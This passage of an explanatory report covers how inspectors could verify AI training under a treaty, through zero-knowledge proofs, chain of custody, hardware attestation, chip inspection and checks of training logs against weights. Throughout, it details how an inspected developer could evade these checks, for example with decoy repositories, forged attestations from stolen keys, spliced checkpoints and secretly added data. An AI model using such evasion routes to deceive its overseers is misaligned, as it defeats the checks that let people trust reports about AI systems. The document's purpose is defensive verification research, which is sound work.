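A zero-knowledge proof is a stricter way to check a secret model, and it doesn't rely on another model's judgment. In such a proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer can commit to a model and then prove, for example, that it reaches 95% accuracy on a test dataset. Customers can later demand proof that their answers come from the same model.

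*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., July 2026) showed that such a certificate can mislead even when the cryptography is sound. Many schemes let the developer see the audit data before committing to a model. The developer can then construct training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well on the audit data and badly elsewhere. One model in the paper scored over 99% on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Standard statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data didn't reveal the manipulation.

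Of the nine published schemes reviewed, six were at least partly vulnerable, some because their papers envisaged using public datasets. The proofs correctly described the model's behaviour on one fixed dataset, but the auditor wanted to know how it would behave on unseen data. The schemes had assumed that behaviour on the fixed dataset was a reliable guide to this.

The proposed remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test data, independent of the model and its training data. The auditor can't reuse the test once a developer has seen it. For an AI verifier, the equivalent would be to have the company commit to its submission before it learns the detailed questions, so that it can't tailor its files to them.

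Good timing doesn't fix every such gap. Luck and colleagues also attacked certificates of differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals little about any one record in its training data. The developer adds several copies of the records it wants to expose to the data, then follows the certified training procedure exactly. The copies reduce the protection far below the certified level, and the developer doesn't need to know about any test.

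Full proofs also require a lot of computation, so some designs combine them with sampling. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Immaculate, in which the operator produces a full proof only for a random sample of a model's answers. A hash chain binds the rest. Lowering the sampling rate reduces the computation needed, but also the chance of catching a rare violation.

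### Signed records from the first file to the last

A commitment protects a file only after it is hashed, so the inspecting party also wants to know how the file was produced and who has handled it. In arms control, this is called chain of custody. The *NuDiVe2022 documentation*, which covers a 2022 exercise in dismantling a mock warhead, defines it as continuous documentation of the warhead's state and location. For a checkpoint, the chain would run from the program that writes it to the sealed room where the AI verifier reads it.

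Software engineers have tools for documenting the early part of the chain of custody, which they call provenance. A system called in-toto produces a signed statement for each step in building software. SLSA builds on it by defining levels of assurance for such statements, and Sigstore's Rekor is a free public log in which developers can record them. According to Santos, these systems show who performed which step on which inputs.

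In AI development, the first statement might cover a script that filters raw text into a training dataset, and would list the hashes of the script, the raw text and the finished dataset. The statement for the training run would list that dataset's hash among its inputs and the checkpoints' hashes among its outputs. The last step is model signing, in which the developer hashes the finished weight files and signs the list of hashes, so that anyone who receives the model can check that it is the developer's version. An AI verifier could follow these hashes backwards from the weights and find any step whose inputs don't match an earlier step's outputs.

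Provenance tools mainly protect users who trust a developer but worry that an intruder has tampered with its software. In a treaty inspection, the developer is the suspect, and it holds the signing keys. It could produce validly signed statements for a decoy repository, or sign a statement that names a harmless dataset in place of the forbidden one. At SLSA's higher levels, the service that builds the software signs the statement instead of the developer. This helps if the service is independent, but a company that builds software in its own data centres would still be vouching for itself. The chip could sign the statement instead, through attestation.

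### Seals, witnesses and a mock warhead

A file altered in transit no longer matches its hash, so files don't need guards the way warheads do. But the inspecting party also depends on the device that computes the hashes, the device that holds its signing key and the computer that runs the AI verifier, all of which may sit for years in a building that the inspected party controls. These machines need physical seals, cameras and people who watch each transfer to make sure nobody opens them.

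Nuclear disarmament offers a tested precedent for chain of custody. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an exercise in Norway in June 2009. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state that had promised to dismantle its bombs, and Britain played inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Over several days, the hosts took it apart in stages while the inspectors tried to follow the part representing its plutonium core from one sealed container to the next.

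The inspectors swept the rooms with radiation monitors to make sure nobody had hidden other material there, then had the rooms and containers sealed. The hosts supplied the seals, so the inspectors covered each one with glitter in glue, which sets in a random pattern that is hard to copy. They photographed the patterns and later compared old and new photographs to see whether anyone had swapped a seal.

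To check the contents of a closed container, the two countries had jointly built a detector called an information barrier. It measured the radiation, showed a green or red light, and immediately deleted the measurements. Like the AI verifier, it was meant to allow inspection while protecting secrets, but it was much simpler. Because its output revealed so little, both sides had to trust the device itself, so they designed it together from parts that either could inspect.

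The inspectors concluded with high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the declared process, even though the chain of custody had some obvious weaknesses. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles proved almost impossible to seal. The inspectors could neither examine nor seal some covered equipment, which might have hidden a container for smuggling material out. The hosts supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and nobody checked it for tampering during the exercise. Norway and the United Kingdom also noted that relations between the teams became friendlier as the work went on, which may have raised the inspectors' confidence more than the evidence did.

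A second exercise, in December 2010, went worse for the inspectors. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes how the countries swapped roles and moved to a real British weapons establishment, where the hosts had orders to put security first. The hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't work out which routes someone might use to divert material, or judge whether the seals and the detector would be effective. AI developers are likely to be just as reluctant to explain the layout of their data centres, and inspectors who don't know where the cables run can't tell whether they have sealed the right places.

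### Where custody begins

The 2009 exercise was successful, but none of its measures could confirm that the object at the start was the weapon Torland had declared. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. The green light meant only that the container held the declared kind of radioactive material. The inspectors asked for documents about the weapon's history, but these were of limited value unless measurements and other evidence supported them.

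The UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* defines chain of custody as giving confidence that the items leaving the dismantlement process came from the object that inspectors authenticated at the start. Authenticating that object is a separate task.

Software makes the problem worse, because a company can copy a file. When inspectors follow a real warhead into storage, they know it isn't also on a missile. Following a set of weights to the sealed room doesn't rule out that the company has kept other copies, or that its customers use a different model.

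The treaty company could also start its deception before the first hash. It could set up the decoy repository on the day the treaty takes effect, have engineers add plausible changes every week, commit to each change on time and deliver the result under seal. Every hash would match and every seal would be intact. It could instead start a declared run from a model trained on the forbidden dataset a month before the treaty, and the logs would accurately show only the harmless training that followed. In both cases the inspecting party would have an unbroken chain of custody back to a file the company chose.

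## Hardware attestation of code and weights

In the schemes described so far, the inspected party computes the first hash itself, so it can hash a decoy instead of the real file. With hardware attestation, the chip hashes a program while loading it and signs the result. This gives the inspecting party evidence about the program that a machine is using, not just the copy in the submission.

### How attestation works

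Attestation takes four steps:

1. A program starts in the protected part of a chip, and the chip hashes the program's code. This hash is the measurement.
2. The program can add a little data of its own, such as the hashes of its input and output. It can also add a random number that the inspecting party has just sent, which stops the company from reusing an old statement.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the added data with a built-in key that ordinary software can't read.
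4. The inspecting party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the hash that the expected program should have.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the steps in a small experiment with chatbots. A developer wants to prove to users that each answer went through a public safety filter, without disclosing the rest of the chatbot. The filter runs in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, and each answer can come with a signed statement containing the filter's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The researchers tried to cheat by changing a line of the filter's code, a byte of the signed statement or the answer shown to the user, and the user's check caught all 210 attempts. Signing took about a tenth of a second, and running inside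 the enclave made the chatbot and its filter roughly 25 to 38% slower.

But the signature proves only that the filter ran. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught just 54% of the unsafe material in the test. Since the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer could also practise offline until a harmful answer got through. Similarly, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that a trusted computer can certify that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is right. If a training program copies a false dataset name from a settings file into its log, the chip will still sign its attestation of that program.

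A measurement that the chip takes at startup doesn't cover files the program opens later, which usually include the model's weights. Linux can hash each file as the system opens it and add the hash to an append-only record, which the chip can include in its signed statement. To check the weights, a verifier needs this record as well as the startup measurement.

### When the program is secret

If a program is open source, the inspecting party can compile it and compute the reference value itself. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same source code always produces exactly the same program. The treaty company's training code is secret, so only the company can supply the reference value.

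The inspecting party then learns very little from a match. A match confirms only that "something with this digest is running" (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*). The company could supply the hash of a program that loads the forbidden dataset, and all its machines would correctly report that hash.

An AI verifier could read the source code and judge whether it follows the rule. But the chip measures the compiled program, whose hash has no visible relation to the hash of the source code. The inspecting party still needs to know that the running program was compiled from the code the AI verifier read.

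### Linking the audit to the running machine

Imamura's solution uses two extra enclaves. One runs a build program, following a method that Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. It hashes the secret source code and build settings, compiles the code, and works out the measurement that a chip would report for the finished program. The other enclave runs an audit program, which hashes the same source code and settings, examines the code and produces a verdict. In each enclave, the chip signs the results. Together with the ordinary attestation from the machine in use, the inspecting party has three signed records:

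| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Build | Hash of the source code; hash of the build settings; measurement of the finished program |
| Audit | Hash of the source code; hash of the build settings; the audit's own settings; the verdict |
| Machine in use | Measurement of the program it is running |

The inspecting party accepts the verdict only if the build and audit records contain the same hashes for the source code and build settings, and the machine's measurement matches the one in the build record. It never sees the source code or the finished program. The build and audit programs must be public so the inspecting party can compute their measurements and check that the company hasn't altered them.

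This is a better defence against a decoy repository than Rowstron's prototype, which did not tie the audited files to a running machine. If the treaty company has the decoy audited but compiles its real code, the hashes of the source code will differ. If it has the decoy audited and compiled but runs the real program, the machine will report the wrong measurement. If it submits one codebase with a hidden section that a build setting switches on, the hash of the settings will differ. If it rewrites the build program to sign a false measurement, the build program's own measurement will no longer match the public version's.

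Weights don't need to be compiled, so to guard against substitute weights, the audit program tests the weight file directly and signs the file's hash along with the verdict. The machine that serves customers runs an open-source server program, which hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in the attestation. A different model would have a different hash, so the scheme would also catch a company that switched models after the audit, provided the inspecting party keeps requesting fresh attestations. The inspecting party can request them only from machines it knows about.

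Omitted files are harder to detect. Suppose the company shows the verifier 3,999 of the 4,000 files in its repository, leaving out the script that fetches the forbidden data. If the script is part of the training program, the program compiled from those files will have a different measurement from the one in use. But if the script runs on another machine and delivers a finished dataset, omitting it won't affect any of the three records.

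The scheme also does little about doctored logs, because a false log can be hashed too. The inspecting party could trust a log only if an audited and attested program wrote and hashed it as the events happened. And the scheme wouldn't reveal a model trained in secret, because the company wouldn't request certificates for it.

### Weak points in the scheme

The company also decides which certificates to present, and Imamura notes that it could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Imamura recommends that the inspecting party prescribe the audit settings. That may be enough for a conventional code scanner, which gives the same answer every time, but an AI verifier's answers can vary. If it wrongly passes a forbidden program one time in 20, and each attempt is independent, a company that tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of at least one pass. The inspecting party could issue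 a random number for each audit and require the AI verifier to take all its randomness from that number, so that repeating the audit should give the same answer. Imamura's certificates don't include such a number because they are meant for reuse.

A corrupted build tool could defeat the scheme. A compiler can insert instructions that aren't in the source code, and the signed build record would then link clean source code to a program that breaks the rule. Outsiders can look for such a compiler because the build program is public, but this only helps if someone finds the problem. Programs also load shared libraries when they run, and the company can change a library without changing the program's measurement, so the machine has to measure the libraries separately.

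Imamura has so far built only part of the audit step. The prototype ran inside an Intel enclave, where it checked a Python script's syntax and scanned it for security flaws with Bandit, a conventional tool. It then produced a signed statement linking the findings to the script's hash. It didn't include an AI auditor, the build step or a running machine at the end of the chain. An AI auditor would need a larger enclave that extends to a graphics chip, which some recent Nvidia chips allow.

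### Certificates for training

A verifier can check where a program came from by recompiling its source code, but repeating a training run is expensive and usually gives slightly different weights. Evidence of the weights' origin therefore has to come from the original run.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the security start-up Mithril Security built AICert, an early attempt at hardware attestation. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes how a security module in the server first measures the software that starts the machine, then ties the hashes of the training procedure and data to the hash of the resulting weights. AICert worked only for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and needed data that was publicly available online. No third party had audited it.

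*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to more of a language model's life cycle, with separate certificates for preparing data, training, fine-tuning, testing and answering questions. Each certificate lists the hashes of that stage's inputs and outputs. For training, the inputs are the dataset, the model's architecture, the training settings and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces for the model), and the output is the trained weights.

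The dataset creates a practical problem because it is usually too large for the enclave's memory. It stays on an ordinary disk that the company controls, so the company could let the enclave hash the permitted data and then swap in other data before the training program reads it. PAL\*M's answer is to hash each record at the moment of use. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary hash chain would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M therefore multiplies the records' hashes together, using a special kind of arithmetic that keeps the result at a fixed size:

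dataset hash = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*)

Here *d*ᵢ is the *i*-th record and *h* is a hash function. Because multiplication gives the same result in any order, the dataset hash is the same whatever order the records are read in. Including the record's number prevents the company from supplying record 7 when the program requests record 3.

Hashing records one by one can be slow. When Chantasantitam and colleagues calculated statistics for BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, hashing each record raised the time from about 332 minutes to 577. Hashing the whole dataset in protected memory took about three seconds. In training, the computation on each record takes much longer than hashing it, and they report less than 11% extra time for common operations.

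The experiment covered training the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 and fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion weights, using a single Nvidia H100. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, more than 3,000 times as many as that GPT-2 model, and a frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once. The design may well work at that scale, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

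An inspecting party can link these certificates. For the treaty company, an AI verifier would read the training dataset inside an enclave, which would sign the verdict along with the dataset's hash. If the training certificate lists the same hash, the company trained the model on the data that the AI verifier read. This helps detect an altered copy of the forbidden dataset, which a hash comparison would miss because the altered copy has a different hash. Fine-tuning certificates also list the hash of the starting model. If the company starts from a model that it trained on forbidden data before the treaty, the inspecting party will see that the starting model has no certificate of its own.

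All this depends on the training program doing what its certificate describes. Baker and colleagues warn that a company could disguise weights or data entering or leaving a cluster. A certificate that labels one file as data and another as weights is therefore only as reliable as the checks on the code that handled them. Reliably detecting disguised weights and data is still an unsolved problem.

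### Could the chips record every run?

Genuine certificates don't help if the company can discard the ones it doesn't like. Baker and colleagues think secure boot might prevent this. Secure boot is a startup check that lets a chip run only system software with an approved signature. If the company can't disable the check, and the approved software issues a certificate for every job, the company can't use the chips without creating a record.

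The company could still hide the record afterwards, so Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this. A chip could store a count of its certificates that can only go up. If the count is 412 and the company hands over 411 certificates, one is missing. Each certificate could also state how many chip-hours the job used, and the inspecting party could compare the total with the chip-hours available. A stricter option is a chip that slows down unless it regularly receives confirmation that the inspecting party has its latest certificates.

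With these additions, attestation would help with completeness as well as authenticity. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, an inspecting party could use it to check that the declared uses of chips are accurate (1A), that they comply with the rule (1B) and that known clusters have no large undeclared uses (2A). It wouldn't reveal a hidden data centre (2B), because the party can't request certificates from chips it doesn't know exist.

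This is still an outline, and it assumes that secure boot is hard to defeat. According to Baker and colleagues, companies including Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX have had failures in their versions of it. The approved software would also have to stay in place for as long as the chip is in use, because a company could otherwise pass a check and then install something else. Proposed remedies include checks at unpredictable times and a counter in the chip that reveals such a swap.

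### The owner has physical access

Cloud companies sell attestation mainly as protection for customers against the companies' own staff and software. Attestation has to withstand more in a treaty inspection, because the inspected party owns the machines, controls the building and can spend months working on a chip in a laboratory. Most designs don't claim to withstand an attacker with that much physical access. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, and Imamura excludes them from the formal part of his.

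TEE.fail, academic work published in 2026, showed that someone with physical access can extract the signing keys of current trusted hardware. According to Imamura, the equipment costs less than $1,000. Anyone who has such a key can forge attestations. The treaty company could use it to sign a false measurement for its decoy repository, a favourable verdict that no AI verifier gave, or a training certificate naming a harmless dataset. If the inspecting party accepts a signature from any genuine chip, the company needs only one stolen key, not one from each of its 100,000 chips. To make a stolen key less useful, the inspecting party would have to tie each certificate to a particular chip in a known place.

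A manufacturer that learns of an attack can revoke the affected certificates, and the company then has to repeat its builds and audits on repaired machines. But this works only if the attack becomes public and an update can fix the flaw.

Imamura advises keeping the machines used for building and auditing away from anyone with a reason to cheat, and suggests using a neutral cloud provider with well-guarded data centres. That is reasonable for two businesses, but rival states would have the same doubts about this provider as about one acting as an outside witness. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that both sides guard, where the inspecting party supplies the chips and the inspected party controls what leaves the building.

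Either arrangement could protect the machines used for building and auditing, but not the ones that train the model and serve customers. Those have to stay in the company's data centres, and the chain ends with their signatures. The inspecting party could put cameras and guards around those machines, but would then rely on the guards as much as on the cryptography.

The wider security record of such hardware isn't encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for protected computing and secure startup. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of the security module that AICert relies on, even though it had a high security certification. Some products have improved. iPhones, for example, are much harder to break into than they were in the early 2010s. But chipmakers have commercial reasons to put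 speed and early release ahead of security, and they usually can't fix flaws in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

### Changes made at the factory

A chip could also be compromised before it leaves the factory. A hardware trojan is a hidden change made during a chip's design or manufacture, such as one that leaks a secret when the chip receives a particular signal. If either government can influence the designer or the factory, the other has reason to worry about such changes.

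Most AI chips come from American designers, and the security of their built-in signing keys depends on how the designer and manufacturer handle them. If China were inspecting American companies, it might suspect that the US government could obtain those keys and forge attestations for the companies. When inspected itself, China might suspect that the chip running the AI verifier would leak Chinese code. Baker and colleagues list secure key creation among the problems that an untrusted designer raises.

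The most thorough check is to take chips apart. A laboratory removes a chip's layers one at a time, photographs each under an electron microscope, and compares the result with the manufacturer's disclosed design. Somebody then has to check the design itself for backdoors. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but Baker and colleagues think laboratories could save time by examining a different layer on each of many copies, or by scanning only the part of the chip that handles security.

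Taking a chip apart destroys it, so the inspecting party can only check a sample. If 1% of the company's chips have a trojan, a random sample of 300 will probably include one of them. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume, those 300 chips would cost $9 million. But the company could alter far fewer than 1% if a few altered chips are enough to produce false certificates. If 10 chips among 100,000 were altered, the inspecting party would have to destroy about 26,000 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

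Cheaper tests would therefore be very useful. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) finds that the industry has ordinary tests of whether a chip works and expensive forensic examination, but nothing in between that can detect unauthorised changes at scale. It proposes measuring the chips' power use and sending only chips with unusual readings to the laboratory. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, tested a related method. Power measurements revealed a trojan when it became active, but feeding the chip random inputs was an impractical way to find the rare input that activated it.

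Some hardware changes may go undetected even under a microscope. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the working draft on checks between rival governments, cites researchers who built trojans by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon. These trojans were nearly impossible to detect because they added no circuitry and left the layout unchanged.

### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

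Many researchers would respond by building better hardware. The best-known proposal is a family of designs called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG). As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes them, a separate "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors every instruction and piece of data that goes in or out. This lets it count the chip's operations without counting any twice. In some versions, it can also stop the chip from doing work that breaks the agreed rules.

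Separating the two jobs means the AI chip can remain fast, secret and complicated while the monitoring device is slow, simple and open to inspection. Both states could help design the device, supervise its manufacture and take apart random samples. Its software could also be small. Baker and colleagues point out that some open-source programs for isolating one piece of software from another have tens of thousands of lines, compared with millions for Linux, which makes it more realistic to prove mathematically that they are correct. It might be possible to retrofit the simpler versions of the device, but the strongest ones require new hardware around the chip.

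FlexHEG research is still young and received $4.1 million in grants in 2024. A device that can stop a chip gives power to whoever controls it, and a state might fear that a rival would use a treaty dispute as an excuse to switch off the state's data centres. Some designs would therefore require several parties to approve any shutdown.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends that researchers "strongly de-prioritize" processors that two rival states are both supposed to trust, and calls such mutual trust "borderline impossible". Much of its case comes from nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust. According to the draft, they have failed with anything more complex than extremely minimal chips. The information barrier that Norway and the United Kingdom built together is consistent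 with this, since it was very simple. The draft also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

Its alternative is for each state to rely on its own hardware. Both states' devices would examine the same evidence in the inspected party's building, and a verdict would leave the building only if the two devices agreed. The states would share only simple parts that contain no logic, such as the glass splitters that copy light from a cable. Neither state has to trust the powerful chips that do the heavy computing. A small trusted device gives such a chip the inputs but withholds the claimed result, so the chip can't copy it.

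Baker and colleagues, who regard FlexHEG-style devices as promising, agree with the other camp that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough. Both camps want the trusted parts to be small and separate from the AI chip. They disagree mainly about whether two rivals could ever vet the same programmable device, and whether a tamper-proof enclosure could compensate for having no guard.

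For an agreement in the next few years, the draft has the stronger case because it needs no new AI chips and doesn't rely on anyone proving that a chip is free of hidden changes. The longer term is less certain, because thirty years of failure in nuclear verification suggest that the problem is hard but don't prove it can't be solved. Faster chip scanning and better proofs of software could make a modest shared device acceptable.

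The draft's approach also has drawbacks. Securing a processor's supply chain to the standard of even one country's national security agencies takes years. Either state can block a verdict by making its own device give a different result, so the parties need a limit on unexplained faults and a procedure for investigating them. The inspecting party also loses attestation's main attraction, a signed record from the chip that did the work. It must instead infer from the outside what that chip was doing, which Baker and colleagues warn leaves more room for error and evasion.

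## Whether the training logs account for the weights

An inspector that can't rely on the chips' signatures can still test the company's logs against the model, because the training described in accurate logs should produce the model's weights. To pass such a test with doctored logs, the company would also need a harmless dataset that appears to produce the weights it submitted.

The test requires a full training record, which contains the training data in the order of use, the code, the settings, the checkpoints and the random seeds (numbers that determine the program's random choices). The inspecting party then checks that this record could have produced the weights and that no different record could have. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls these two properties faithfulness and uniqueness. A plausible record proves little if the company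 can construct an equally plausible one that leaves out the forbidden data.

### Why forging a record can be easy

Training consists of many small steps. At each step, the program feeds the model a batch of data and measures its error, called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

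new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a setting that controls the length of the move. The starting weights are normally random numbers.

If the company can choose any starting point, it can declare that training began at the final weights and took no steps. That record is consistent but reveals nothing about the training data. A subtler forgery starts close to the final weights and covers the remaining distance with a short run on harmless data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes another trick, in which a company reports one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Each short run could then fall below the treaty's threshold for declaration.

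### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the basic defence, which is to rerun parts of the training. They mainly had ownership disputes in mind, where a developer wants to prove that it trained a model that someone else has stolen. The developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps, along with the settings, a list of the data in each batch and hashes of that data. An inspector then does the following:

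1. Check that the starting weights look random or, if they come from an earlier model, that the earlier model has its own proof.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. Choose the largest moves in each pass through the data, and rerun those stretches from the earlier checkpoint.
4. Accept the record if each result is within a set distance of the later checkpoint.

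Checking only the largest weight changes saves computation. A forgery is also most likely to show up there, because ordinary training changes the weights gradually, while a forger who joins two unrelated models has to bridge a large difference between their weights.

The security argument assumes a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. Jia and colleagues calculated that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training the model. But a company bound by a treaty did train the model, so it has the true record to work from. Shavit points out that it might also be willing to pay for the training twice to hide a violation.

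Choi and colleagues describe two of the ways later researchers found to deceive the original scheme. A forger can pick starting weights that pass a statistical test for randomness but are close to the target. A forger can also create artificial data, or put real data in a special order, so that each gradient pushes the weights towards the target. An inspector who reruns these steps gets roughly the checkpoints in the record.

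### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. Suppose a company trained its final weights on dataset *D*\*, and submits a record naming dataset *D*. A valid protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

If the record is honest, Pr(accept) ≥ 1 − δ₁

If *D* differs from *D*\*, Pr(reject) ≥ 1 − δ₂

δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below 1/2. The second condition has to hold against any computationally feasible forgery, including one that takes more computation than the original training. Choi and colleagues don't claim to have proved that their method meets this standard, and describe it as a toolkit of heuristics. Rerunning the entire training would come closer to meeting it, but a government that did so routinely would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined.

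Their method makes forgery harder by taking away the company's choice of starting weights and data order. The company hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes the results together with a short random number *r* of its own choosing:

seed = hash(hash(*d*₁), hash(*d*₂), …, hash(*d*ₙ), *r*)

Public formulas turn this seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of the data gives a different seed, and so completely different starting weights and data order. A forger can no longer design data to push the weights in a chosen direction, because the weights each batch will update depend on a seed that doesn't exist until the data is final.

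The forger could still try many seeds, hoping one leads to the right final weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would not work. In a layer with *b* units, shuffling the units gives *b*! arrangements that behave identically but have different weights, and training from a random start is equally likely to end at any of them. The argument assumes that these arrangements lie far apart, which is not true of every network.

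### Catching invented checkpoints by what the model remembers

Even with a fixed seed, a company could invent most of the checkpoints and hope that the inspector reruns only a few stretches. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test that covers every stretch. A model does slightly better on data it has just seen than on similar data it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. For a data item *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define memorisation as

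*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen data − loss on *d*

For example, if the average loss on unseen data is 3.2 and the loss on *d* is 3.0, memorisation is 0.2. The useful measure is how much an item's memorisation rises from one checkpoint to the next. In an honest record, this rise is generally largest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on the item. The seed also determines which data the company sets aside as unseen, so the company can't pick convenient examples.

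The inspector can test a small random sample of items from each stretch. If the recorded order is false, each item has an even chance of jumping by more than the median item in the dataset. The chance that at least 70 out of 100 items would do so is then about 1 in 25,000.

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The run had 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000. Choi and colleagues also examined three published Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion weights, whose developers had released the exact order of the training data. Choi and colleagues then simulated four kinds of cheating.

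One way to falsify a training log is to join the early checkpoints of one run to the later checkpoints of another, which would hide whatever data the second run had used before the join. When this was tried, the weights jumped suddenly at the join, and the later checkpoints failed a memorisation test because they showed no memory of the data listed before the join. A second experiment smoothed out such a jump with artificial checkpoints, made by averaging the two sets of weights in varying proportions. This could hide any irregularity in the loss, but the artificial checkpoints failed the memorisation test even when it used only 1% of the data.

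A company could also skip some of the data it claims to have used. To check, the inspector finds the jump size that a tenth of the unseen items fall below, then counts how many claimed items fall below it. If the company skipped half the claimed items, that half will behave like unseen data, so at least 5% of all claimed items should fall below that size. The test distinguished an honest GPT-2 run from one that skipped as little as 5% of the data, although it worked poorly on the smallest Pythia model.

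The fourth kind of cheating, secretly adding data, matters most for the treaty. The memorisation test can't detect it, because the inspector doesn't know which items to test, but rerunning the affected stretch of training reveals it. In GPT-2, rerunning exposed added computer code that made up 5% of one stretch, or about 25 million tokens (0.3% of the whole run). In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, it exposed an addition of 1/32 of one of the run's 143 stretches, or about 0.02% of the run.

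These fractions are small, but 0.02% of a run of 15 trillion tokens is about 3 billion tokens, and a forbidden dataset of biological sequences could be smaller than that. The inspector also has to rerun the right stretch. If a company adds data throughout the run, a few stretches picked at random will probably include some of it. A large addition in one place usually moves the weights farther than normal, which shows the inspector where to look. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few stretches would go undetected.

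Their method also can't detect individual copyrighted works, hidden triggers planted with a few examples, or small direct edits to the weights. A company might hide a large addition by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports, or by skipping some declared data to make room for the secret data. Choi and colleagues didn't establish how well these tactics would work.

The new tests require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting reruns. For a run of 1.2e26 operations, they would occupy 1,000 of the treaty company's chips for about 45 days at 40% of peak speed. Sampling a tenth as much data, which was sometimes enough in the experiments, would cut that to under five days. The inspecting party would need these chips inside the sealed environment, since the tests use the weights and the data. For reruns, Choi and colleagues suggest the company could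 repeat a disputed stretch of training on its own machines and save checkpoints more often, so the inspector has less to recompute.

A more serious limitation is that the company must know all its training data before it starts. In reinforcement learning it doesn't, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task. Developers could fix a new seed for each large batch of data as it arrives, but this doesn't help when the data depends on what the model does next.

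### Snapshots that every record must explain

All these tests check a record that the company chose to submit. Shavit proposed tying the record to evidence that the company's own chips collect. Every chip would occasionally pause and save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory to storage. It would also hash the snapshot, then either keep the hash where only the chip's built-in software can write or send it to a server that the inspecting party trusts. For every snapshot that an inspector finds, the company would have to provide a training record that leads to those weights.

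The snapshots have to be taken at random times, or the company could load harmless weights just before each one. A single chip usually holds only part of a large model, but that part contains millions or billions of numbers. A company would find it very hard to invent a different training history that ends with exactly the same numbers.

Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips, collect the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit assumed one snapshot per chip every ten days. If a company has 100,000 H100 chips and does a run of about 2.5e26 operations where the limit is half that, inspecting about 60 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. The treaty company's run of 1.2e26 is harder to catch because it is only just over the limit of 1e26. If an inspector finds a snapshot from before the run crossed the limit, the company can hand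 over the true record up to then and claim training stopped there. Only snapshots from the last 0.2e26 operations prove the violation, so by Shavit's formula the inspecting party would have to check about 380 chips a year.

Having the chips themselves record snapshots would address both doctored logs and undeclared runs, as long as the inspecting party knows about all the chips. It also depends on software that the company can't disable, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The same chips can run climate models and other non-AI work, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell which jobs should produce snapshots, so some chips would have to be exempt.

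Shavit's scheme was a design, and he listed checking the records as an unsolved problem. His experiments with Choi and Duvenaud later that year tested a partial solution, but they did not test the snapshots themselves. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that there was not yet a technical way to check developers' claims about training, and that regulators still relied on self-reporting.

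### Why the same training gives different weights

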